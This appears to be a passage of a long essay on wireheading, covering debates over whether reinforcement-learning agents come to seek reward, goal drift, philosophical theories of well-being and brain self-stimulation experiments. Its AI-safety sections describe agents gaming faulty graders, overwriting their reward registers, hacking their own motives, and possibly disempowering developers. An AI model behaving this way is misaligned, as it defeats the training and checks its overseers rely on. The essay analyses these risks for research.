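Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive (wanting more reward, all else being equal) from a strong one (wanting only reward). He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. Food, friendship and many other things also get credit for rewards, and each becomes desirable in its own right.

The order in which an agent learns things also matters. Suppose a child learns that sweets lead to a reward of 5, and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. Sweets already predict the full 5, so the difference between the reward and the prediction is zero. The demon therefore makes no change, and the idea of the brain signals gains no value. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".

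In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026), Byrnes says that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He also claims that people do not mainly want reward. These claims are compatible because a desire that comes from the reward function can be for something other than reward, such as justice.

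### Four ways that learned goals can change

An agent that starts with harmless goals may not keep them. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four ways an agent's effective goals can change.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Learning changes what the agent values | A person comes to like mushrooms |
| Representation drift | Learning changes how the agent interprets what it values | A person decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection |
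| Motivation hacking | The agent deliberately alters its own motives or rewards | A person accepts an implant that produces constant ecstasy |
| Representation hacking | The agent deliberately alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

Fixing an agent's goals in its code is the obvious remedy for motivation drift, but it makes representation drift more dangerous. An agent with the fixed goal of making people happy might start with conventional methods and later conclude that forcing heroin on them fits the goal better.

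People have some protection against this because their values spread by association. A Christian who loses their faith may keep helping the poor because helping has become valuable to them in itself. But the same process causes motivation drift, and it can lead someone who values real rabbits to value simulated ones too. Herd and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between learned, human-like motives, which risk drift and both kinds of hacking, and fixed goals, which reduce those risks but could be catastrophically misinterpreted.

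The implant in the table switches itself off long enough for its owner to meet their physical needs. Someone who judges the offer by their present goals will refuse it, while someone who adds up future rewards will accept. Herd and colleagues think that even the first person might be tempted. People have never tried such a device, but they have learned from trying other new pleasures that these tend to be good.

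This weakens Byrnes's explanation of why an agent would refuse a first dose. If the machine had learned a general liking for new sources of reward, and this added 10 to the value of an untried drug, the first dose would be worth 7 instead of −3, which is more than cleaning is worth. An agent may therefore want a drug it has never tried if it has had enough experience of others.

The realistic agent judges predicted consequences by its present goals. This method would guard against motivation hacking, but Herd and colleagues point out that it requires far more computation than relying on learned associations. As a compromise, the agent could use those associations to choose what to think about and run the full check only on actions. Neither version prevents representation hacking unless the designers also define the goals so carefully that no simulation can satisfy them.

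They also note that existing drugs are poor at providing rewarding experiences over the long term. An artificial agent that can edit its own reward system would not face that limitation, so the fact that most people do not put drugs before everything else is weak evidence that such an agent would show the same restraint.

### The case for learned reward-seeking

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response to Turner, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The case for expecting trained models to seek reward requires only that seeking reward be a useful general strategy that training can find and strengthen, not that the models resemble AIXI.

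If training covers 1,000 kinds of task equally often, a habit that helps with one kind is strengthened in only one episode in a thousand, while the strategy "work out what the grader rewards, then do it" can earn reward in every episode. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that broad training might strengthen reward-based thinking in this way. He replied that training would equally favour agents that simply do the rewarded activities, so a desire for reward is only one motive that could produce the behaviour.

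If the grader makes mistakes, the two motives no longer lead to the same reward. Suppose that in 2 per cent of cases it accepts only a wrong answer. An agent that wants to do the real task gets an average reward of 0.98, and one that seeks reward and understands the grader gets 1. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each strategy's share of the agent's behaviour by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Reward-seeking would then grow from a thousandth of the agent's behaviour to half in about 340 rounds.

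This gives Turner's opponents a reason to expect training to move an agent away from the intended task, but not enough reason to expect wireheading. An agent that wants to pass the grader's checks would also score 1, without caring about the number in its register. Training favours a desire for the number itself over a desire to pass the checks only if the two sometimes lead to different scores, as they would if the agent could alter the number during training.

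The opposing case is stronger for a model that has learned about its own training. In Turner's original example, the robot learned to care about rubbish before it had a concept of reward. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, some of it about AI and reward, and only later goes through reinforcement learning. It can therefore begin reinforcement learning already reasoning about what the grader will reward, and rewards can reinforce that reasoning. Byrnes's "finders keepers" offers less protection against a desire for reward here, because the model already has the concept when reinforcement learning begins.

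Turner conceded this point in 2025. He said he had not understood in 2022 how much language models know before reinforcement learning begins, and that he now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did then. He also worries that models may learn the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and then behave accordingly. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce an agent that mainly pursues its reward signal.

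Byrnes has become more definite about which systems worry him. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026) warns that choosing actions through reinforcement learning and search tends to produce ruthless agents, but he mostly exempts current language models because they get most of their abilities from imitating text. If he is right, good behaviour by language models is weak evidence that the planning agents he has in mind would behave well.

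Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* identifies some form of reward-seeking or fitness-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive that would take few resources to satisfy. Fitness-seeking means wanting whatever makes training or developers favour the model. The essay proposes satisfying such motives so that the AI has less to gain from disempowering its developers. Like the caps discussed earlier, this would work only if the AI's desire for reward has a limit, which training does not guarantee.

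### What each side predicts

Both sides expect agents to exploit faulty tests if training has rewarded this, so the behaviour alone cannot show which side is right. More useful evidence comes from situations where doing the task, gaining the grader's approval and raising the recorded number require different actions.

| Situation | Agent that values the task | Agent that seeks the grader's approval | Signal-maximising agent |
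|---|---|---|---|
| It can finish the task unscored or get a score without finishing | finishes the task | takes the score | takes the score |
| It learns that the grader now favours something users dislike | keeps serving users | changes its behaviour | changes its behaviour |
| It can overwrite its reward register for the first time | leaves it alone, or guards it against changes | may leave it alone, since overwriting it does not win approval | overwrites it |

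If reward-seeking is a general strategy, it should become more common as training covers more tasks and models learn more about their graders. It should also appear in unfamiliar tasks, where the agent has to work out what earns a high score. If Turner is right, agents should mostly repeat the kinds of behaviour that training strengthened, including any cheating, and should rarely abandon a task to pursue the reward signal.

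Turner sets a demanding standard for being proved wrong. An agent must choose a higher signal over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and must try to influence the signal itself. This behaviour must result from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that teach the agent to maximise reward. An agent that cared only about passing checks would not meet this standard, even though it could neglect people's interests almost as thoroughly as one that did.

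Turner also cautions against relying on what a model writes about its motives. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may want reward for its own sake, but it may also be using the phrase to mean doing well, repeating language from texts about AI, or treating reward as a means to another goal.

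## Whether choosing the signal over health and security is a mistake

The four positions concern what an agent will do, not whether it makes a mistake by giving up its health for a high reading. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about the human version of this question, in which a person gives up health for pleasure. Their answers depend mainly on what they think makes a life go well for the person living it.

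### Hedonism

Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, distinguishes two doctrines called hedonism. Prudential hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad in itself. Psychological hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain motivate people. A person could accept one without the other, for example by believing that people want many things for their own sake but benefit only from the pleasure these bring.

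For a prudential hedonist, health and security matter only as means to pleasure. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years with 60 units of pleasure a year, or 2,400 in total. A treatment would raise the yearly figure to 100 but shorten their life by ruining their health, though they wouldn't feel any worse. Taking it would be a mistake if it left them 20 years, for a total of 2,000, but refusing it would be a mistake if it left them 30, for a total of 3,000. Prudential hedonists therefore have reason to protect their health only for the pleasure it contributes, including pleasure far in the future.

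The Greek philosopher Epicurus was a hedonist, but he would probably have refused the treatment in either case. His *Letter to Menoeceus* describes the goal of life as health of the body and freedom from disturbance in the mind. He thought that once pain has gone, pleasure can vary but not increase. A person already free of pain and fear would therefore gain nothing from the treatment, because this view in effect caps satisfaction rather than giving health a weight of its own.

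Epicurus also thought that prudence, the ability to work out which pleasures will lead to more pain later, was the source of all the other virtues. It teaches people to satisfy natural desires, such as hunger, which is easy to do, and to drop groundless ones, such as the desire for fame, which have no limit. He valued security because people who fear their neighbours have no peace of mind, and he recommended a quiet life as the best way to be secure.

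But a cap makes the treatment pointless only for someone who is already content. Epicurus accepted this consequence, writing in his *Principal Doctrines* that he would have no reason to blame dissolute people if their pleasures freed them from fear and pain and taught them the limits of desire. So he could not object to a person in constant pain who used direct stimulation to end it for good. His cap is also open to doubt, because many people would say that their best days are much more pleasant than days when nothing hurts.

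Plato's *Philebus* contains an older challenge. Protarchus, defending pleasure, says that a life full of the greatest pleasures would lack nothing. Socrates asks him to imagine that life without memory, knowledge, reasoning or true belief. Protarchus could not remember past enjoyment, predict future enjoyment, or know that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates says this would be the life of a jellyfish or a shellfish, and Protarchus has no answer. They also reject a life of thought without any pleasure and conclude that a good life needs both.

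A hedonist can reply that people enjoy remembering and looking forward, so the shellfish's life is worse because it contains less pleasure. But this reply implies that a shellfish that lived long enough would have a better life than any human being. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to think that more than pleasure matters.

### The paradox of hedonism

Even if only pleasure is good, aiming at it may be a poor way to get it. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). One of his examples is a hunter who keeps thinking about his own enjoyment and so never gets caught up in the chase.

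Dietz, in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, argues that the paradox can support an objection to hedonism as a theory of well-being, though he thinks some sophisticated versions of the theory escape the objection. Buscicchi regards the paradox as a contingent practical problem. This seems right for direct stimulation, because a device that produced pleasure whatever its user was thinking about would remove the problem.

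Without such a device, a hedonist needs some way around the paradox. Railton (1984) proposes one in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He distinguishes subjective hedonism, the view that people should choose their actions by asking what will make them happiest, from objective hedonism, the view that they should do whatever will in fact make them happiest. A "sophisticated hedonist" aims for the happiest life available but is not committed to subjective hedonism.

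Railton compares this person to a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. A coach tells him to devote himself to the game itself. He does so, comes to love playing for its own sake, and wins more. He would have abandoned the change if his play had not improved, but he no longer thinks that winning is all he cares about. Similarly, a hedonist who notices that the happiest people are loyal to their friends can set out to actually become a loyal friend rather than just seem like one.

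The hedonist's commitments then meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He often acts for his friends' sake, but he would not act as he does if it kept him from leading the happiest life he can.

### Whether these commitments are real constraints

Railton argues that a commitment with such a condition attached need not be a disguised means. People who think it must be, he says, confuse caring about something for its own sake with caring about it above everything else. A parent can be committed to both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, although at most one of these commitments can take priority if they conflict. A person holds a commitment for its own sake if it gives them reasons to act directly, without relying on some other goal. Railton adds that ordinary friendships are also conditional, since they can fade when a friend moves abroad.

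*The tennis players paradox* (2010) objects that the player changed his goals in order to win, and in doing so showed himself that winning was not all that mattered. *Morality and Alienation* argues that giving up the pursuit of happiness in order to be happy requires a contradictory will. Railton's example seems to survive this second objection, because the player spends months acquiring a habit of attention and does not have to want and not want to win at the same moment. The first objection is harder to answer, but it concerns what the player now values, and a hedonist can accept that the player values things other than pleasure while denying that any of them is good for him.

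Railton's account implies that these commitments constrain a hedonist only while they are the best available source of happiness. If a device offered far more happiness than friendship does, the sophisticated hedonist would have reason to leave his friends. Railton notes that affection rarely changes overnight and that a sensible hedonist does not keep reassessing his attachments, so habit might delay the change, but the hedonist would have no reason to resist it.

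Railton also considers a stronger kind of commitment. The happiest people may be those who would knowingly turn down a happier life for the sake of something else, and in that case a hedonist has a reason to stop believing in hedonism. Some invented figures show when this would pay. Suppose unconditional loyalty produces a life worth 80, conditional loyalty produces one worth 70 because it makes friendships shallower, and the device would give 100. If p is the chance that someone offers the device at the start, the conditional friend can expect

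70 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 70 + 30p

Unconditional loyalty is the better policy as long as p is below one-third. A person who adopted it would refuse the device if it turned up. By the standard of objective hedonism, that refusal would be a mistake, even though it came from the character that was best to have. So hedonism can justify acquiring a real constraint only when the override is unlikely, and even then it cannot justify the refusal that the constraint produces.

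### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They could feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, unaware that they were there. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use the machine, and many philosophers took this as a decisive argument against hedonism. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish".

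A common reconstruction of the argument runs as follows:

1. If prudential hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside can make it good or bad for the person living it.
2. A life in the machine can feel as good as a real life, or better.
3. Most reasonable people would choose the real life, even if they set aside their duties to others.
4. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
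5. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it is good for them in itself.
6. Something besides how a life feels is therefore good for people, and prudential hedonism is false.

The argument needs the fifth premise to get from what people value to what is good for them. Most people also value wealth, but it does not follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) sets out the empirical case against the third and fourth premises, which concern what people choose and why.

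*Experience Machine* (2016) offers a different reading of Nozick, in which he thought that reflecting on the case directly reveals hedonism to be false and did not infer anything from people's choices. If so, surveys would matter less to his argument, though they could still show whether other people reach the same conclusion on reflection.

### Testing the intuition

A rival explanation for the refusals is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 per cent took the chance to swap. People also tend to value a possible gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss, so life in the machine might have to be much better than their present life before they would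 switch.

Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had not studied philosophy to imagine that they had lived their whole lives in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

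Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave each first-year student in four marketing and philosophy classes one of seven scenarios. Some got Nozick's original scenario. Others had to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. Boris had to choose between reality and the machine for the rest of his life, and would not remember choosing.

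Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a revised version of the Boris story in which both lives would be equally long and happy. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, returned to asking people about their own lives. He told one group that the machine would be far more enjoyable than reality and would simulate the people they loved. He told another group the same, adding that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

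| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010 | stay in the machine or return to an unspecified real life | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | stay or return to prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | stay or return to wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's original | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, with a more enjoyable machine life | 55% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Boris, with equally enjoyable lives | 10% |
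| Weijers, 2019 | enter alone | 42% |
| Weijers, 2019 | enter after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real. The Monaco result is his strongest evidence, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. The prison result may show mainly that people dislike prison. Each group had only 24 students, so one student's answer changed a result by about 4 percentage points. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

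Weijers's results, which come from larger groups, suggest several causes. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as worrying that the machine would malfunction. In an earlier run in 2011, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) chose the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in one, compared with 45 of 93 (48 per cent) when he had not. Weijers later attributed 12 points of a 40-point shift from Nozick's original to balancing the status quo in this way, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing other distractions. Status quo bias therefore seems to be an influence but not the main one.

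Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested that people refuse to move because they would lose particular things they value, especially relationships. Weijers's 2019 surveys fit this, since the share choosing the machine rose by 26 points once reality no longer contained family and friends. Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. The result is awkward for hedonists too. It suggests that about a quarter of people would stay with their real family rather than have a more enjoyable life with simulated, improved versions of them, even though they would not know, once inside, that a machine was producing their experiences.

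Rowland objects that Weijers offered Boris extra pleasure along with the machine. A person could think that reality is good in itself and still advise him to take the machine because so much pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the pleasure equal, 73 of the 81 respondents chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the survey for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

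A more serious problem is that reality costs nothing in Rowland's version. Buscicchi calls this the Freebie Problem. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure is good for people, but thinks that contact with reality is worth 10 units if they are wrong. With 100 units of pleasure in either life, the real one has an expected value of

100 + 0.05 × 10 = 100.5

This near-hedonist picks reality but would switch if the machine offered one extra unit of pleasure. Rowland's 90 per cent could therefore include many people who give reality almost no weight.

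Taken together, the surveys count against the claim that most people would refuse the machine no matter what it offered. They fit better with the view that many people value real relationships and contact with reality, but would give them up for enough pleasure. Values held in this way limit the pursuit of pleasure only up to a point, as health does when it is one term in a weighted sum.

### The hedonist's explanation

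Hedonists can accept that people care about contact with reality for its own sake and still deny that it is good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires. On this account, we come to want contact with reality because it has usually led to pleasure, or at least kept us out of trouble. Our intuition against the machine then reflects what has been useful, not what has value in itself. The paradox of hedonism strengthens this explanation. People who care about things other than pleasure tend to end up with more of it, so we should expect happy people to dislike the machine even if hedonism is true.

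The argument depends on a strong claim about how desires form, and the experience machine seems to count against that claim, since many people turn down the more pleasant option. A hedonist can answer that pleasure shaped these desires but they now operate independently of it. This is plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that our desire for reality could have arisen even if reality had no value in itself. The same reasoning might undermine the belief that pleasure is good, because evolution would have favoured liking pleasure whether or not it was good. Hedonists need to explain why introspection is trustworthy about pleasure but not about anything else.

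### Getting what one wants and feeling that one has it

According to the main rival to hedonism, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Versions of this view differ on whether a desire benefits a person only if the world becomes as they want it to be, or whether it is enough for them to believe that it has.

Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who thinks that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version of his life he is right, and in the other they are all deceiving him for their own gain. The two lives feel exactly the same to him. They are equally good if all that matters is believing that one's desires are fulfilled, but if the desires must actually be fulfilled, the deceived man is worse off even though he never finds out.

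The same is true of health. If a person wants to be healthy and takes a drug that makes them feel healthy while their liver fails, they feel fulfilled but don't get what they wanted. On this version of the desire theory, a trade that hedonists would accept can therefore be a mistake.

Its verdict depends on what the person wants, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the minority who want to enter the experience machine would, on this theory, be better off inside. If all of someone's desires are for states of mind, the two versions give the same answers. A person who wants only a high reading gets what they want by taking control of the register. Unlike the businessman, they are not deceived, because the reading really is high.

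Desires can also change during a life, as when a person who wants health now becomes addicted and wants only the drug. Hibbard's argument from health shows what such a person will choose if they judge by their present desires, but not which desires determine how well their life goes. If a life goes well when it satisfies the desires the person has at each moment, an addict who can always get the drug may have the better life, because one desire is easier to satisfy than many that conflict. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain why the later desires count for less.

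### Frankfurt's addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt offered a way to rank conflicting desires. He used the term "second-order volitions" for people's wishes about which of their desires should move them to act.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks the addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own made him do it. The willing addict has an equally irresistible craving but is delighted with it, and would try to restore it if it began to fade. He could not have abstained either, but he takes the drug of his own free will. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has both desires and does not care which one he acts on.

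On this account, the strength of a desire does not determine whether the person endorses it. Someone could choose pleasure over health every time because he craves it more, and still not endorse the craving. The unwilling addict's choice would then be a failure by his own standards, and this conclusion would not depend on any claim about what is good for people in general.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is only another desire. If a person can disown a craving, they could also disown the wish to be free of it, and adding a third level postpones the problem. Watson preferred to ask what the person judges worth pursuing. Frankfurt held that a person can end the regress by identifying decisively with a desire, but this does not explain why the decision should have more authority than the craving.

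Direct stimulation adds a further difficulty if it changes what a person wants to crave as well as what they crave. An unwilling user then becomes a willing one, and by Frankfurt's test their later use is fully their own. If that seems wrong, it must matter how a person came to endorse their craving, as well as whether they endorse it. Someone who approves of the drug because of its effect on them would then have less authority to speak for themselves than they had when they first refused it.

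### Trading health for the register

Suppose an agent gives up its health for a permanently high reading. These views disagree about when that is a mistake:

| View | The trade is a mistake if… |
|---|---|
| Prudential hedonism | it reduces the total pleasure in the agent's life |
| Epicurus's hedonism | the agent was already free of pain and fear, or the trade will bring them back |
| Felt fulfilment of desires | the agent will feel that it has less of what it wants |
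| Actual fulfilment of desires | the agent wanted to be healthy more than it wanted the reading |
| Several things good in themselves | the goods it loses outweigh the pleasure it gains |

Frankfurt's account does not belong in the table because it concerns whose choice the trade is, not whether the agent is better off.

For both kinds of hedonist, whether the choice is a mistake depends on whether the agent feels what the reading measures. They hold that a number nobody experiences has no value in itself, so an agent that ruined its body to raise one would give up something useful for nothing. If the reading measures pleasure, and the pleasure lasts, a prudential hedonist has no objection to the choice.

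Someone who believes in several goods need not count health among them either. Railton's tentative list contains happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty, each with a weight. Health and security are not on it, though most of the listed goods are hard to attain without them. An agent that could keep its knowledge and friendships in a failing body would have lost little by this list's standard. Someone who thinks it has still lost something important must add health as a good in itself.

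The hardest case is an agent that wants only a high reading. If a good life consists in having one's desires actually fulfilled, the agent makes no mistake by taking control of the register. If something such as knowledge, friendship or health is good for the agent whether or not the agent wants it, taking control is a mistake, but correcting the agent's beliefs about value would not change its behaviour unless it also cared about living well.

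## What animals and people do when they can stimulate reward directly

Since the 1950s, researchers have given animals, and a few people, a switch that stimulates the brain's reward circuits, and have recorded how they use it. These subjects still need food, water and sleep, so the experiments help to show whether such needs can compete with a signal the subjects can trigger at will.

### The first experiments

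Olds and Milner found the effect by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), Olds was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. For their 1954 paper, he and Milner implanted electrodes in 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that turned on the current. SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give the share of time the rats spent responding.

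| Electrode site | Rats | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate area | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum or caudate | 2 | 4–6% | 3–4% |
| Medial lemniscus or medial geniculate | 3 | 0% | 4–31% |

The effect clearly depended on the site, and the three rats in the last row may have found the current unpleasant. Most sites had only one or two rats, so the figures give at best a rough idea of how the effect varied between sites. They also don't show whether a rat would neglect its needs, because the tests with the current on lasted about three hours a day and the rats could eat normally outside the box.

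In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported hourly pedal-pressing rates for many more sites. Rats that got nothing for pressing soon fell to about five presses an hour. Rats with an electrode at the front of the forebrain pressed about 200 times an hour. The rate was often about 5,000 for the posterior hypothalamus and reached 7,000 for one part of the midbrain. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, 36 led rats to stimulate themselves, 11 led them to avoid the current, and the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

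At the best sites, a rat began searching the box eagerly after its first shock and learned to press the pedal within a minute or two. This fits Byrnes's claim that a few actual rewards would be enough to make an agent want a reward button. Rats also learned to run through a maze to reach the pedal. Over four days, their average time for the first run of the day, before they had received any current, fell from more than 100 seconds to 12. They seem to have remembered the reward and gone looking for it.

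Olds measured how much pain the rats would accept for stimulation. They could stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours would for food.

### Whether rats press until they die

A teaching sheet from ENS Lyon, a French higher-education institution, repeats a popular version of these findings, in which the rat stimulates itself without stopping even to eat. Some accounts add that it keeps pressing until it dies.

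Olds describes less extreme behaviour. In a 48-hour test, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes seemed to have had enough sooner. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times when given 24 hours.

Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat stimulate itself at any time for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping before the experimenters ended the test. But a rat cannot live for 20 days without water, so it must have left the lever often enough to drink. The result shows that unlimited access need not be fatal, but a single rat is not enough to establish what is typical.

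The best support for the popular story is an experiment published by Routtenberg and Lindy in 1965. Hungry rats could eat for only a short period each day, and could also press a lever for brain stimulation during that period. Some gave up so much food for stimulation that they starved.

Rats can therefore starve themselves, but the feeding schedule in Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment matters. A rat that always has food available can press the lever for 20 hours a day and still have four hours to eat. In this experiment, any time a rat spent on stimulation reduced the only time it had to eat, and it could not make up a missed meal until the next day. To avoid starving, it would have had to foresee this while the stimulation lever was in front of it.

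One possible explanation is that the current takes away the rats' hunger, much as Metoyer's simulated agent could reset its needs to zero. Rossi and Stutz tested this in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*. They gave hungry rats a choice between stimulation and food, and thirsty rats a choice between stimulation and water. The rats that preferred stimulation to food also preferred it to water. When the experimenters delivered the current regardless of what the rats did, it did not substantially reduce how much they ate or drank. The rats seem to have chosen the current because it was a stronger reward, not because it reduced their hunger.

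### What happens when stimulation costs more

A rat's choice when both rewards are cheap does not show which one it would give up if they became expensive. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in the amount taken / percentage change in price

In experiments with rats, effort takes the place of money. Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (1988), in *A cost-benefit analysis of demand for food*, tested the idea that demand depends on the effort spent per unit of food. They varied this ratio by changing the number of lever presses required, the weight of the lever, the number of pellets and the chance of getting them.

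In the following invented example, the elasticity is about −0.1 for food and −2 for stimulation. A 1 per cent rise in the work required for each reward therefore reduces the rat's food intake by about 0.1 per cent and its stimulation by about 2 per cent.

| Presses needed for each pellet or stimulation | Pellets | Presses for food | Stimulations | Presses for stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 800 | 4,000 |
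| 10 | 93 | 930 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 87 | 1,740 | 50 | 1,000 |

When each reward takes the least work to get, the rat works eight times as hard for stimulation as for food. When each reward takes four times as much work, the rat still gets 87 per cent as much food as before, but only about 6 per cent as much stimulation. Its greater effort for stimulation when both are easy to get therefore doesn't show that it hardly cares about eating.

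Hursh and Natelson found this kind of difference in 1981. As rewards became harder to earn, rats took less stimulation but largely maintained their food intake. The rats had to earn all their food within the experiment (a "closed economy").

Rats behave differently in an open economy, where they also get food outside the test. Green and Rachlin, in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, gave rats two levers with different rewards and varied how much pressing each reward required relative to the other. The rats were least willing to switch between food and water, which fits Vamplew and colleagues' point that eating more does not make up for having nothing to drink. *On the neural computation of utility* reports that brain stimulation readily substitutes for both food and water in an open economy. A rat that skips food in such a test loses little, because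 it can eat later.

Together with the starvation experiment, these results suggest that hunger can limit the pursuit of stimulation if a rat has time to respond to it. Hunger then works somewhat like the thresholds discussed earlier, because the rat secures most of its food and puts its remaining effort into stimulation. But requiring more effort reduces stimulation only if the rat has to keep making that effort. A machine that could permanently set its register with a single write would need to act only once, so increasing the effort required per reading would not restrain it afterwards.

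### Sweetened water and cocaine

Drugs also act on the brain's reward circuits, but in one experiment about 94 per cent of rats preferred sweetened water to cocaine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave 43 rats two levers. One injected cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day, the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices between them.

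The researchers checked several other explanations in smaller groups:

- Thirst did not explain the result, because rats preferred cocaine to plain water.
- Raising the dose of cocaine from 0.25 to 1.5 milligrams did not change the preference, although 3 milligrams would have caused convulsions.
- Delaying the sweetened water by up to 18 seconds weakened the preference slightly but did not reverse it.
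- Raising the price of both rewards from two presses to eight strengthened the preference for saccharin.
- Eleven rats had first had cocaine available for six hours a day over three weeks, and had increased their intake from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day. They soon came to prefer the sweetened water too.

The experiment is strong evidence that rats do not automatically choose cocaine over every other reward, even after taking a lot of it. It is much weaker evidence that a concern for health restrains drug use, because saccharin has no calories and its taste falsely signals food. The rats preferred sugar to cocaine just as strongly, but they had enough food without it.

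The amount of access also matters. *Is Sweetened Water Solution More Reinforcing Than Cocaine*, from an Oxford University Press textbook, notes that animals in earlier studies with limited drug access sometimes chose food or sweetened water over cocaine. But when experimenters gave rodents and monkeys unlimited access to stimulant drugs, some took them until they lost a great deal of weight and died. The story of the animal that presses until it dies is therefore closer to the truth for these drugs than for electrodes. These deaths may not result from self-neglect alone, because the drugs can also poison the animal directly.

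### People with electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients' brains and let some of them stimulate themselves. In one early test, a patient who had not eaten for seven hours kept pressing a lever even after the experimenters brought in an attractive tray of food. He glanced at it repeatedly and later said that he knew he could have stopped to eat. However, he continued at the same rate after the experimenters turned off the current. He stopped only when they told him to, and then ate heartily. He may have kept pressing because he thought they wanted him to, rather than because he, like the starving rats, preferred stimulation to food.

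Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient, a man with narcolepsy, carried a stimulator with several buttons for 17 weeks, and a counter recorded how often he used each one. According to José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind*, he most often used the button that stimulated the septal region. Pressing it made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another reason to press it.

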